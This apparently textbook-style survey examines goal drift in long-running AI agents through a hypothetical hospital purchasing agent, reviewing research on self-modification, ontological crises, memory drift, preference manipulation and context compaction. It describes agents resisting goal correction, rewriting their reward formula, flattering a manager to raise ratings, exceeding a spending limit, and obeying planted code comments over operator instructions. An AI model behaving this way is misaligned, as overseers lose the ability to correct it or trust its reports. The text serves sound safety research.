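The purchasing agent stockpiled saline because its forecast had changed, not its goal. Over a long run, the goal can change too. The agent may rewrite it, find that it no longer fits what the agent has learned about the world, or come to interpret it differently. The people the agent works for may also change what they want, sometimes because of what the agent did. The same change may count as damage or repair, depending on the standard used to judge it.

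### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

On day 140 a technician lets the purchasing agent edit its own configuration files so it can speed up a slow stock query. One of the files contains the reward formula. If the agent deleted the penalty for shortages, it could stop buying saline and score better every day.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) argued that a capable agent would leave its goal unchanged. The agent would judge a change of goal, like any other action, by its effect on its current goal. An agent that loves books can foresee that it would burn them if its goal were to burn books, so it would reject that change. Omohundro therefore expected almost all sufficiently powerful systems to protect their goals.

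He allowed three exceptions. A goal might refer to its own stored formula, for example by rewarding the agent whenever that formula equals zero. The formula might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might gain from a visible commitment, such as adopting a taste for revenge that deters attackers. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that an agent may accept a changed goal when the alternative is worse for its current goal. If the hospital threatened to replace the agent unless it accepted a new formula, the agent might prefer a formula that kept half of its old goal to one that kept none.

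The argument assumes that the agent judges the edit by the old formula. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed how much depends on this. They describe a goal as a utility function u, which scores each history of actions and observations between 0 and 1. Let hₖ be the history up to step k, and uₜ the utility function that the agent has at step t. The agent could value its future by the goals it will have later,

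E[ uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

or by the goal it has now,

E[ uₜ(hₜ) + γ uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

The agent must also predict its own later actions, and it may or may not realize that an edit will change them. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents:

| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Either | Installs a goal that is always satisfied |
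| Ignorant | Its present goal | The present one | Is indifferent between edits, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The edited one | Makes only harmless edits |

Under Theorem 14, the hedonistic agent's best possible edit is to adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything. The agent then expects a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it change its utility function by typing a command. After using the command, it no longer has a reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving so that nobody can change the function back.

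The ignorant agent expects to keep acting as it does now no matter what it edits, so it values every edit equally (Theorem 15). It might delete the shortage penalty by accident while tidying the file.

Under Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function in the situations it reaches. The agent does not install a policy that would let saline run out in October, because that policy lowers the value of the future as the agent judges it today. It can still speed up the stock query. The theorem does not rule out tampering with inputs, so an agent that never changed its formula might still falsify the stock count that the formula uses.

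*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. This argument is weak when applied to the realistic agent, which by definition counts the later losses before it makes the change. But it does suggest that agents preserve their goals because they value the future in a particular way, which designers may or may not have built in, and that good reasoning alone does not guarantee goal preservation.

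Preserving a goal also preserves its mistakes. Suppose the hospital finds an old product code for saline in its list of essentials and wants to correct it. The realistic agent resists, because it sees the correction as a plan to spend money on something worthless. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also warn that an agent that is supposed to refine its goal as it learns what people want may edit itself to stop learning, and that one that is supposed to experiment may edit itself to stop doing so.

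Their theorem also needs an agent that always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered one whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. From today's viewpoint, a loss at step t shrinks by the factor γᵗ⁻¹. The agent may therefore make an edit that looks almost free today but is very costly when that step arrives. Up to a constant factor, the worst-case loss from step t onwards is

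min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this reaches its maximum of 10 at step 67. An edit that made the agent useless from then on would reduce the value by less than 0.01, as judged on the first day. With γ = 0.99, this reaches its maximum at step 918. A short-sighted agent is worse in this respect, though it is safer in some others.

Errors in what the agent knows do not build up in this way. An agent that optimizes perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to ε per step, loses at most about 2ε/(1 − γ) however long it runs, because it refuses edits to itself that look worse under its slightly wrong goal. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and that nobody corrects it, but a hospital can restrict the agent's edits and correct its errors.

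### Goals that depend on an outdated model of the world

Suppose the reward formula penalizes each day on which "the store" has no saline. The agent's world model starts with a single stock figure for the whole hospital. On day 90 the hospital installs scanners in its 40 ward cupboards, and the agent replaces that figure with 41, one for the central store and one for each cupboard. One morning the central store is empty and the cupboards are full. Whether the penalty applies depends on what "the store" means in the new model, which whoever wrote the formula never had to decide because the old model had only one stock figure.

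de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states or objects in terms of which an agent models its environment. His illustration is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it cannot plan until it knows what its goal now refers to.

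A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's observations, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and an agent that cares only about its observations may manipulate them instead.

He proposes to translate the goal with a map φ, which assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

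U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′), summed over the old states s′

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map in the other direction, and chooses the pair so that either model can replace the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the prediction back, with nearly the same result as using the new model throughout. Both models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and uses a program to search for the maps with the smallest total divergence.

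He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best result of ten searches gives the first column of utilities below, and the same map also translates a different goal, to stand in the old third cell:

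| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of reaching the right end stays the same, as almost anyone would expect. The other goal, reaching the third cell, has no obvious translation because it could mean the third from the left or the second from the right. The map favors the second reading and gives half credit for the first. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This holds for the two ends, but the new middle cell returns to itself only about 28 per cent of the time.

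De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. φ also depends only on what the two models predict, while the right translation of a goal depends on why somebody wanted it. For the hospital, φ might well match "the store is empty" to "the central store is empty", because those states go with the same deliveries and stock records, but the hospital cares about whether a nurse can find a bag.

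With the new model, the agent can therefore correct its proxy as well as corrupt it. Neither reading is an error under the old formula, which did not distinguish between them. Only the hospital can say which one it wants, and the agent would have to notice that it needs to ask.

### Rereading the goal after reflection or experience

A language model agent usually has no formula to edit or translate, only instructions and trained habits that it has to interpret.

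To finish a 200-day job, an agent must keep track of what each task is for. It compares suppliers to sign a contract, and signs the contract to keep the wards supplied at low cost. The worry about reflection starts from this ordinary skill, because the agent could go one step further and consider why it follows the hospital's instruction at all. Training has not given it an explicit answer. Developers have trained it to be helpful, avoid harm and complete tasks, but probably not to rank these in every situation.

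If the agent tries to rank its principles, it may test them on imagined cases far from anything in its training, such as having authority over the whole hospital. It might conclude that avoiding harm requires overruling doctors who waste supplies. If it writes that conclusion into its memory, it can affect everything the agent does afterwards. The agent may also try to protect the new interpretation from later revision, for the reasons Omohundro gave.

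There are good reasons to doubt this argument. Training on long tasks rewards finishing them, and an agent that stops to reconsider its purpose gets less done. An agent with decent values would also use them to judge any new interpretation of its goal, much as most kind people remain kind after thinking about ethics. And a language model may have no settled goal beneath its habits for reflection to uncover. The argument is mostly about how future agents might reason, and there is little direct experimental evidence either way. Reflection could also help, since an agent that works out that the shortage penalty exists to protect patients will handle a recall better than one that counts bags.

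The evidence on memory is firmer. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that remember a user's preferences and issue commands to other software, such as an order with a quantity and a delivery date. They wrote 105 scenarios in which a remembered trait, such as cost-consciousness or impatience, had no bearing on the task. In all eight models, irrelevant memories made the commands worse, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. In the hospital, the agent might similarly remember that the manager prefers cheap hotels and then order a lower grade of sterile tubing. Prompt warnings and relevance filters did not fully solve the problem.

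Those rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined the scenarios to stress the models. The instruction stayed the same throughout, but an agent that gives cost a weight nobody asked for is in practice pursuing a somewhat different goal.

Memories can also change as the agent stores them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing can gradually distort what an agent has recorded, including how strongly a user prefers something. Suppose the purchasing agent rewrites its notes weekly, and each rewrite has a 2 per cent chance of dropping the words "except for essentials" from a note about saving money. After 28 weeks, there is a 43 per cent chance that the exception is gone, even though no single rewrite would look suspicious.

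An agent's goal can also change as it learns from its own successes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models on requests for harmful code before and after they had accumulated experience, and found that safety declined. None of the models behaved unsafely without memory, but they did in some runs with one memory system. The agents also learned shortcuts associated with past success and used them where they did not serve the user. In one version of the test, however, the researchers wrote the past experiences by hand, so that version shows what a bad set of memories can do, but not how often an agent would accumulate one.

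*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar decline in agents that adapt their strategies through repeated interaction. When agents benefit from breaking a rule, each success makes the next violation more likely, and initially aligned models moved towards unaligned behaviour. In groups, successful violations spread between agents. The tests used controlled environments built to study this process. An agent whose violations usually fail or get caught should become less likely to break rules.

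Not all such learning is drift. Suppose the agent has noted that the overnight supplier is reliable and that the manager approves orders faster when the summary leaves out expiry dates. Both lessons come from experience and improve the agent's results. By the hospital's standard, the first gives the agent a better way to reach its goal, while the second replaces that goal with getting approval. If the agent's memory records only what worked, the agent can't tell the two kinds of lesson apart.

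### When people's preferences change

So far we have used the hospital's wishes as the standard, but they can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier request or her present one. The choice is harder if the assistant itself changed her mind, for example by soothing her worries about her health because this made her easier to satisfy.

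To describe such cases, they extend the Markov decision process with a variable θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects her judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change both the outside world and the person:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. In one example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Before this happens, Bob wants the agent never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them. Once he is a believer, he wants the agent always to show them. No policy is best under both reward functions, so someone has to choose which one the agent should follow.

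Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, and find a cost in every one:

| Whose preferences count | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | Early views become locked in, and the later person may be miserable |
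| Those the person would have had without the agent | The agent cannot help people improve on them, and may still influence people badly |
| The person's at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at the present step only | The agent is less capable, and some harmful influence still pays |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody must choose, and pursuing those preferences can still lead the person away from them |
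| All of them, each of which must do at least as well as without the agent | Doing nothing may be the only policy allowed |

A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time follows something close to the first rule. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores −100 the first time, because he dislikes it, and 100 each time after that, so the plan is ahead from the third step onwards. The second rule resembles training a language model on people's judgements of its finished answers, which can reward it for flattering them or hiding information.

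An agent that serves a person's original preferences will resist changes to them, so this approach is less safe than it sounds. If Bob is already a believer when the agent learns what he wants, the agent will keep him one and win him back if he starts to doubt. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

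An agent with a longer horizon can gain more from influencing the person who rates it. Suppose the purchasing manager rates the agent each week, and gives it 5 points while it holds 30 days of saline. If it holds only 10 days and fills its summaries with praise for the savings, she gives it 2 points a week for four weeks, then gets used to the lower stock and gives it 7. The second approach catches up at week 10, when both have earned 50 points, and leads by 176 to 140 at week 28. An agent trained on eight-week runs would therefore have no reason to change her mind, while one trained on the full 28 weeks would. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which preferences can change only once, from one set to another. If the average reward is higher after the change, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile under the first rule.

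Shortening the horizon does not always help, because an agent that looks only one step ahead favors clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses readers' trust later. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason.

The ratings do not show whether the manager's change of mind was for the worse. They would be the same whether flattering summaries had dulled her judgement or she had learned that the new supplier delivers overnight and that ten days of stock are plenty. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose example can be retold with the same mathematics so that the influence seems welcome. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the formal model which preferences are the right ones to use.

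Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. They also assume the agent knows everyone's preferences and how these will change, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

The last rule in the table, their own proposal, lets an agent influence people only if its policy is at least as good as having no agent according to every set of preferences those people could come to have. Suppose that in March the manager would rather have no agent than one that holds ten days of stock, but in September she is happy with ten days. At both times, she prefers an agent that holds 30 days to no agent. Under this rule, the agent must keep 30 days. This protects her if the agent would have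 talked her into the lower stock. But if she objected in March only because nobody had told her about the overnight contract, the hospital pays for 20 days of saline it does not need.

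## Goal drift in language model agents during long runs

If the purchasing agent is built on a language model, its goal is a piece of text. Before every action, the software around the model, called the harness, gives the model one long document, called the context. The context starts with the system prompt, where the hospital describes the agent's role and gives its instructions. After that come messages from staff, results from the ordering software and everything the agent has written so far. The model's next action depends on the context and on habits the model acquired in training.

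The instructions make up less and less of the context as the run goes on. Suppose they take 200 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one) and each day of purchasing adds 1,500. The instructions are then 12 per cent of the text after one day and about 0.2 per cent after two months. If the context can hold 100,000 tokens, it fills up on day 67. The harness must then delete or summarize older text, which carries some risk of error, as Chen and colleagues note in their survey of long-running agents.

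An agent can stray from its goal because other text in its context outweighs the instructions, or because the harness has removed the instructions from the context.

### A simulated trader under pressure

Arike and colleagues gave four language models from 2024 the job of managing a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. The system prompt sets a goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies the firm owns. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and money to invest. Some stocks suit this goal and the rest suit a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's purchases indicate which goal it is following. Nobody tells the agent to change its goal, but in the runs with pressure, clients and employees send emails complaining, news articles describe the success of rival funds, and distracting technical questions arrive. If the agent gives in, the news turns favourable.

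For each run, Arike and colleagues calculated φ, the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that suit its goal. The drift score is

drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure), or 0 if this is negative

An agent that invests 80 per cent in the right stocks when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. Negative scores are set to zero before the scores are averaged over 20 pairs of runs, so random variation can look like a little drift. If the difference between the two shares were due only to chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average score would be about 0.02.

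The actual scores were much larger. When the prompt only stated the goal, the models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 over 30 quarters if the goal was cutting emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted furthest from profit. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, reduced the drift significantly for every model. A similar prompt for emissions also reduced drift.

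The agents found it harder to change goals partway. In this version, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions. It then had to notice this, sell the polluting stocks and return to the real goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest runs it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

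Across the models, keeping the wrong stocks was a larger problem than buying more of them. After a temporary period of cost-cutting, a purchasing agent might likewise place its new orders correctly but fail to cancel a standing order for cheaper tubing. A manager who reviewed only new orders would not notice the standing one.

### Newer models and inherited histories

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with newer models and scored each quarter separately:

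drift in quarter t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

The score is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. It returns to 0 if the agent corrects itself, whereas Arike and colleagues' score still counts past mistakes. An agent that invests nothing scores 0.5, so a middling score can mean indecision as well as a changed goal.

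With profit as the goal and a strong prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted again over 30 quarters, but the newer models showed about zero drift. Menon and colleagues then had newer models continue one of the runs in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for ten more quarters, with the old history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, moved further towards the wrong stocks.

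In one variant, the inherited history included a side goal. GPT-4o mini had to pursue lower emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then return to profit. Ten quarters after the switch back, a newer model took over. In a separate test with no inherited history, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions instead. The table lists the models that consistently followed the system prompt. The reasoning versions write out intermediate steps before they act.

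| Model | After 30 quarters of inherited drift | After an inherited 16-quarter side goal | After an inherited 32-quarter side goal | After a rewritten system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | No | No | No |
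| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

Only GPT-5.1 succeeded every time. After a period spent on a side goal, most of the others recognized the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. Part of the difference between the 16-quarter and 32-quarter histories may come from the size of the inherited portfolio. Suppose the fund receives the same sum each quarter and prices do not change. An agent that takes over after 26 quarters of wrong investments, then invests correctly for ten quarters without selling anything, still has 72 per cent of the fund in the wrong stocks. After 42 quarters of wrong investments, the share is 81 per cent.

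A hospital could create the same situation by replacing its agent with a better model halfway through a run and keeping the log. It could also rewrite the instructions on day 100 and find that the agent keeps following the old ones, as Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Inherited histories caused much less drift in a simulated emergency room, where the agent orders a queue of patients. The system prompt tells it to put insured patients first, while messages from the administration and deaths in the queue push it to put the sickest first. Drift here is the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the largest number possible. With two insured patients and one uninsured patient, at most two pairs can be wrong, so the score is 0.5 if the uninsured patient is ahead of just one insured patient.

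Most of the newer models resisted the pressure over 45 steps. After inheriting a history of drift, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably, and after inheriting a side goal, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. An agent can probably also correct a whole queue in one step, but it has to sell off a portfolio stock by stock. They ran only five simulations per experiment, so small differences between models mean little.

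### Instructions that conflict with trained values

While designing their emails, Arike and colleagues found that blunt demands worked less well than appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train into models. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) examined this with programming agents. Each agent handled 12 requests in a small codebase under a rule in its system prompt. One rule required the agent to write passwords directly into the code, which is convenient for testing but insecure, and the opposite rule forbade this. Other pairs of rules set speed against security, or the usefulness of personal data against privacy.

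In half the experiments, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. These ranged from a friendly tip to a notice that outside auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law. The researchers ran each experiment ten times per model and used a program to search the resulting code for violations.

The agents abandoned some rules much more readily than the opposite rules. When the system prompt told GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for the sake of speed and the comments argued for security, its violation rate rose to 100 per cent by the ninth request. It also went from never breaking a rule against anonymizing data to breaking it almost every time once the comments argued for privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy too, and towards security in the password experiment, but hardly at all when the choice was between speed and security. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted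 away from privacy and, under pressure, exported personal records that its system prompt had told it to anonymize.

Some of these violations might be what an employer would want. A careful programmer who found a notice from the legal department would at least stop and ask. But anyone with access to the files can write such a comment, and comments have no authority over the system prompt. The experiment shows that unauthorized text can override an operator's instruction if it appeals to a value the model already has. For example, a supplier could put a line about patient safety in its catalogue and get a purchasing agent to ignore its budget.

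### When a summary leaves out the rule

Suppose that on day 3 the manager writes to the purchasing agent that it must ask her before spending more than 5,000 euros. On day 67 the agent's context is full. Many harnesses then use context compaction, in which a language model replaces the older text with a short summary. The summary lists the open orders, current prices and unfinished tasks, but not the spending limit. On day 68 a ward requests a 9,000-euro pump, and the agent buys it without asking her.

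Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule they were given earlier in a run. In each test, an agent received a rule, then a series of harmless tasks, and finally a request for something the rule forbids. Five of the nine rules were company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. The other four were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checked whether the agent's final command broke the rule.

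None of the seven models broke the rule when it was in the context. After compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of episodes. Without any rule, the figure was 47 per cent. The experiment's 1,323 episodes covered seven conditions, so each figure comes from 189 episodes.

After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59 per cent of episodes, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4 per cent and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule more often after compaction (16 of 27 episodes) than with no rule at all (10 of 27). Chen takes this as a sign that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

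The evidence that violations result from summaries omitting the rule is much stronger. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60 per cent of the time, and when he restored the rule to the same summary, it never did. It also never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the text did not cause the violations. In another test, one model acted on a summary written by another. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 per cent of runs with its own summary and 53 per cent with DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek broke it in 93 per cent of runs with its own summary and 13 per cent with GLM-5.1's. A hospital that tests only the model that places the orders could therefore miss violations caused by the model that writes the summaries.

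The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. Violations did not rise for rules in the system prompt, which the harness kept intact, but rose by 33 to 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message, the agent's memory or a tool's output. The hospital's original instructions would probably survive, but the spending limit in the manager's message might not. Violations rose by 50 points for company policies and 6 for general safety norms, so general safety tests would miss most of this effect. The gap arises because training already discourages a model from disclosing a social security number, but not from buying a pump.

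These tests used short histories and compressed them heavily. Agents broke the rule in 28 per cent of episodes when summaries were limited to 15 words, and in 7 per cent when the limit was 300 words. However, a long run needs many rounds of compaction, and violations rose from 0 to 78 per cent over four rounds. Chen found the same problem in context managers that developers already use. With one widely used summarizer, DeepSeek broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs.

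This is goal drift in the sense that the agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal. But nothing has given the agent a different goal, and it would presumably keep to the limit again if the manager repeated it.

### Telling drift from ordinary error

A long run can also fail without any change of goal, simply because there is more time for something to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple model of this. He used data from METR, a research organization that measures AI agents' time horizons in human working time. In Ord's model, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. If h is the length of task that it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

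P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's chance of failing is the same for each day of work, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work and a 3 per cent chance of completing five. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, failing any of them fails the whole task, and agents recover poorly from mistakes.

The model also predicts that the length of task an agent completes 80 per cent of the time is about a third of h. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts it at only a quarter to a sixth. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that the chance of failure probably falls during a task. He relied on a new analysis that fitted the METR data with the curve

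P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale. The chance of failing in the next minute is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The difference matters for reliable work. If h is ten hours, an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time on tasks of up to nine minutes under the constant model, but only up to about half a minute when k is 0.6.

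A falling failure rate would be evidence against goal drift as a major cause of failure, because drift should do more harm later in a run. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success rate against task length cannot establish that the failure rate falls. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a constant failure rate of 1 per hour, and half are easy, with a constant rate of 0.1 per hour. The agent completes 64 per cent of one-hour tasks. It completes 22 per cent of eight-hour tasks, rather than the 3 per cent expected if every task had the same failure rate, because it still succeeds at many of the easy ones. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Uncertainty about a hazard rate produces hyperbolic discounting in the same way.

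Running each task twice helps to separate these explanations. If a task has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two attempts of length t both succeed is

(e^(−λt))² = e^(−λ × 2t)

which is the chance that one attempt of length 2t succeeds. This remains true on average over easy and hard tasks, as long as their mix does not change with length. If the failure rate rises during a task, two attempts succeed together more often than this.

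Zhao applied the test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five strongest models all pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, this held for three of the five models he could test in the same way, and for none of ten models when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. He also had to assume that repeated attempts are independent, which the data cannot confirm. Even a rising rate need not mean that agents deteriorate, because longer tasks may be harder per minute of human time. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

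Agents might deteriorate because their own mistakes stay in the context and make further mistakes more likely, which researchers call self-conditioning. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake each day, and every earlier mistake adds one percentage point. It would make about six mistakes in 200 days on average, compared with two if the chance stayed at 1 per cent. Zhao points to controlled experiments that score errors step by step or vary a task's length, such as those in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha and colleagues, as a more direct way to study such effects.

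Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine. Menon and colleagues cite it as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Such a failure does not by itself show that the agent's goal has changed.

Drift differs from ordinary error mainly in having a direction. A careless purchasing agent orders too much saline in some weeks and too little in others, while one that has drifted towards saving money mostly orders too little. The trading simulation tests for this direction by offering stocks that suit either goal and applying pressure both ways. In the programming experiments, two models increasingly failed to write the required passwords into the code even when no comments argued against it. A language model checking for deliberate violations found none there, so the agents may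 just have overlooked the rule. But the direction of the errors is not conclusive evidence of drift, as the case of the misread cartons showed.

### What makes agents drift

Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instructions is enough to cause drift. They replaced the period in which the agent pursued its side goal with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than with the real history in almost every case, so text length alone seems to matter little.

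They suspected that agents copy patterns in their context instead. To test this, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. The more random strings an agent had in its history, the more it drifted. Most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant, though. Also, an agent that copies these strings cannot use its trading tools, so it gets the highest drift score without adopting another goal.

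The inherited histories are better evidence for copying because they contain actual investments in the wrong stocks, which the agent can copy. The newer models had already faced 30 quarters of the same kind of pressure without drifting, so GPT-4o mini's past conduct probably caused the drift. Arike and colleagues got a similar result when they swapped histories between two of their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some drift in its purchases when it continued GPT-4o mini's run, and GPT-4o mini did better when it continued Claude's, although most of these differences were not significant.

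Ambiguous prompts explain some of the remaining drift. Menon and colleagues noticed that agents often stated the right goal but did not fully act on it. They added an explicit requirement to the prompt to use the whole budget, including money already in stocks. GPT-5-mini then followed its goal consistently after inheriting a history of drift, which it had failed to do before. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all. An apparent change of goal can therefore be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. For example, an agent told to buy better tubing might not cancel the old order.

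In tests by Menon and colleagues, how consistently a model put the system prompt above later messages did not reliably predict how much it drifted. They had a user directly contradict the system prompt, without any other pressure. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, which fits their strong results elsewhere. Qwen3-235B came next, although it had drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, even though they had adapted well to a rewritten system prompt. A short test of obedience would therefore be a poor way for the hospital to choose an agent for a long run.

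Lost instructions are the most convincing explanation, because Chen could turn the violations on and off by removing and restoring a single rule. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, separates this failure from one in which the agent still has its goal but applies it to the wrong object, such as ordering the right quantity of the wrong saline. In his game-playing system, program code stores the plan outside the model. With the store switched off, the agent abandoned the plan at essentially every step, but it did not start choosing wrong objects. The distinction is useful, but the result adds little to Chen's, since an agent without access to a plan would not be expected to follow it. The result also comes from one game with two usable runs, and the system never completed a level.

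### What simulated tasks leave open

All these experiments put agents under unusual pressure. The emails in the trading simulation keep pushing the agent in one direction, and every choice is between two opposed goals. Chen's agents always receive a request that breaks the rule, while a real purchasing agent might go months without one. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often drift occurs in ordinary use.

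The runs are also short, whereas OpenAI's long-running models may act for days or weeks. The trading runs lasted at most 74 quarters, each a brief exchange of text, and the programming agents handled 12 requests. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times, and a model that drifts in one run out of four would still show no drift in ten runs about 6 per cent of the time.

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Menon and colleagues saw this in some of their transcripts and suggest that it may have led agents to follow the latest message to seem flexible. In real work, the same agents might follow their original instructions either more or less closely than they did in the tests.

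None of these experiments includes a model released since the middle of 2026. The newest models are in Chen's tests, which measured the effect of compaction, not sustained pressure. Newer models may well resist the old emails, as the 2025 models did, but that would not show whether they can recover from a bad history or keep following a rule through dozens of summaries.

Several of the assigned goals were also ones a decent employee might resist, such as treating insured patients before sicker ones, exporting personal data or writing passwords into code. When an agent drifts from such a goal, its training may be working as its developers intended. Keeping the wards supplied with saline raises no such objection, so a purchasing agent might hold to that goal much better. Pressure to drift would more likely come from the hospital's other instruction, to keep costs low.

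## Why behaviour does not settle what an agent is pursuing

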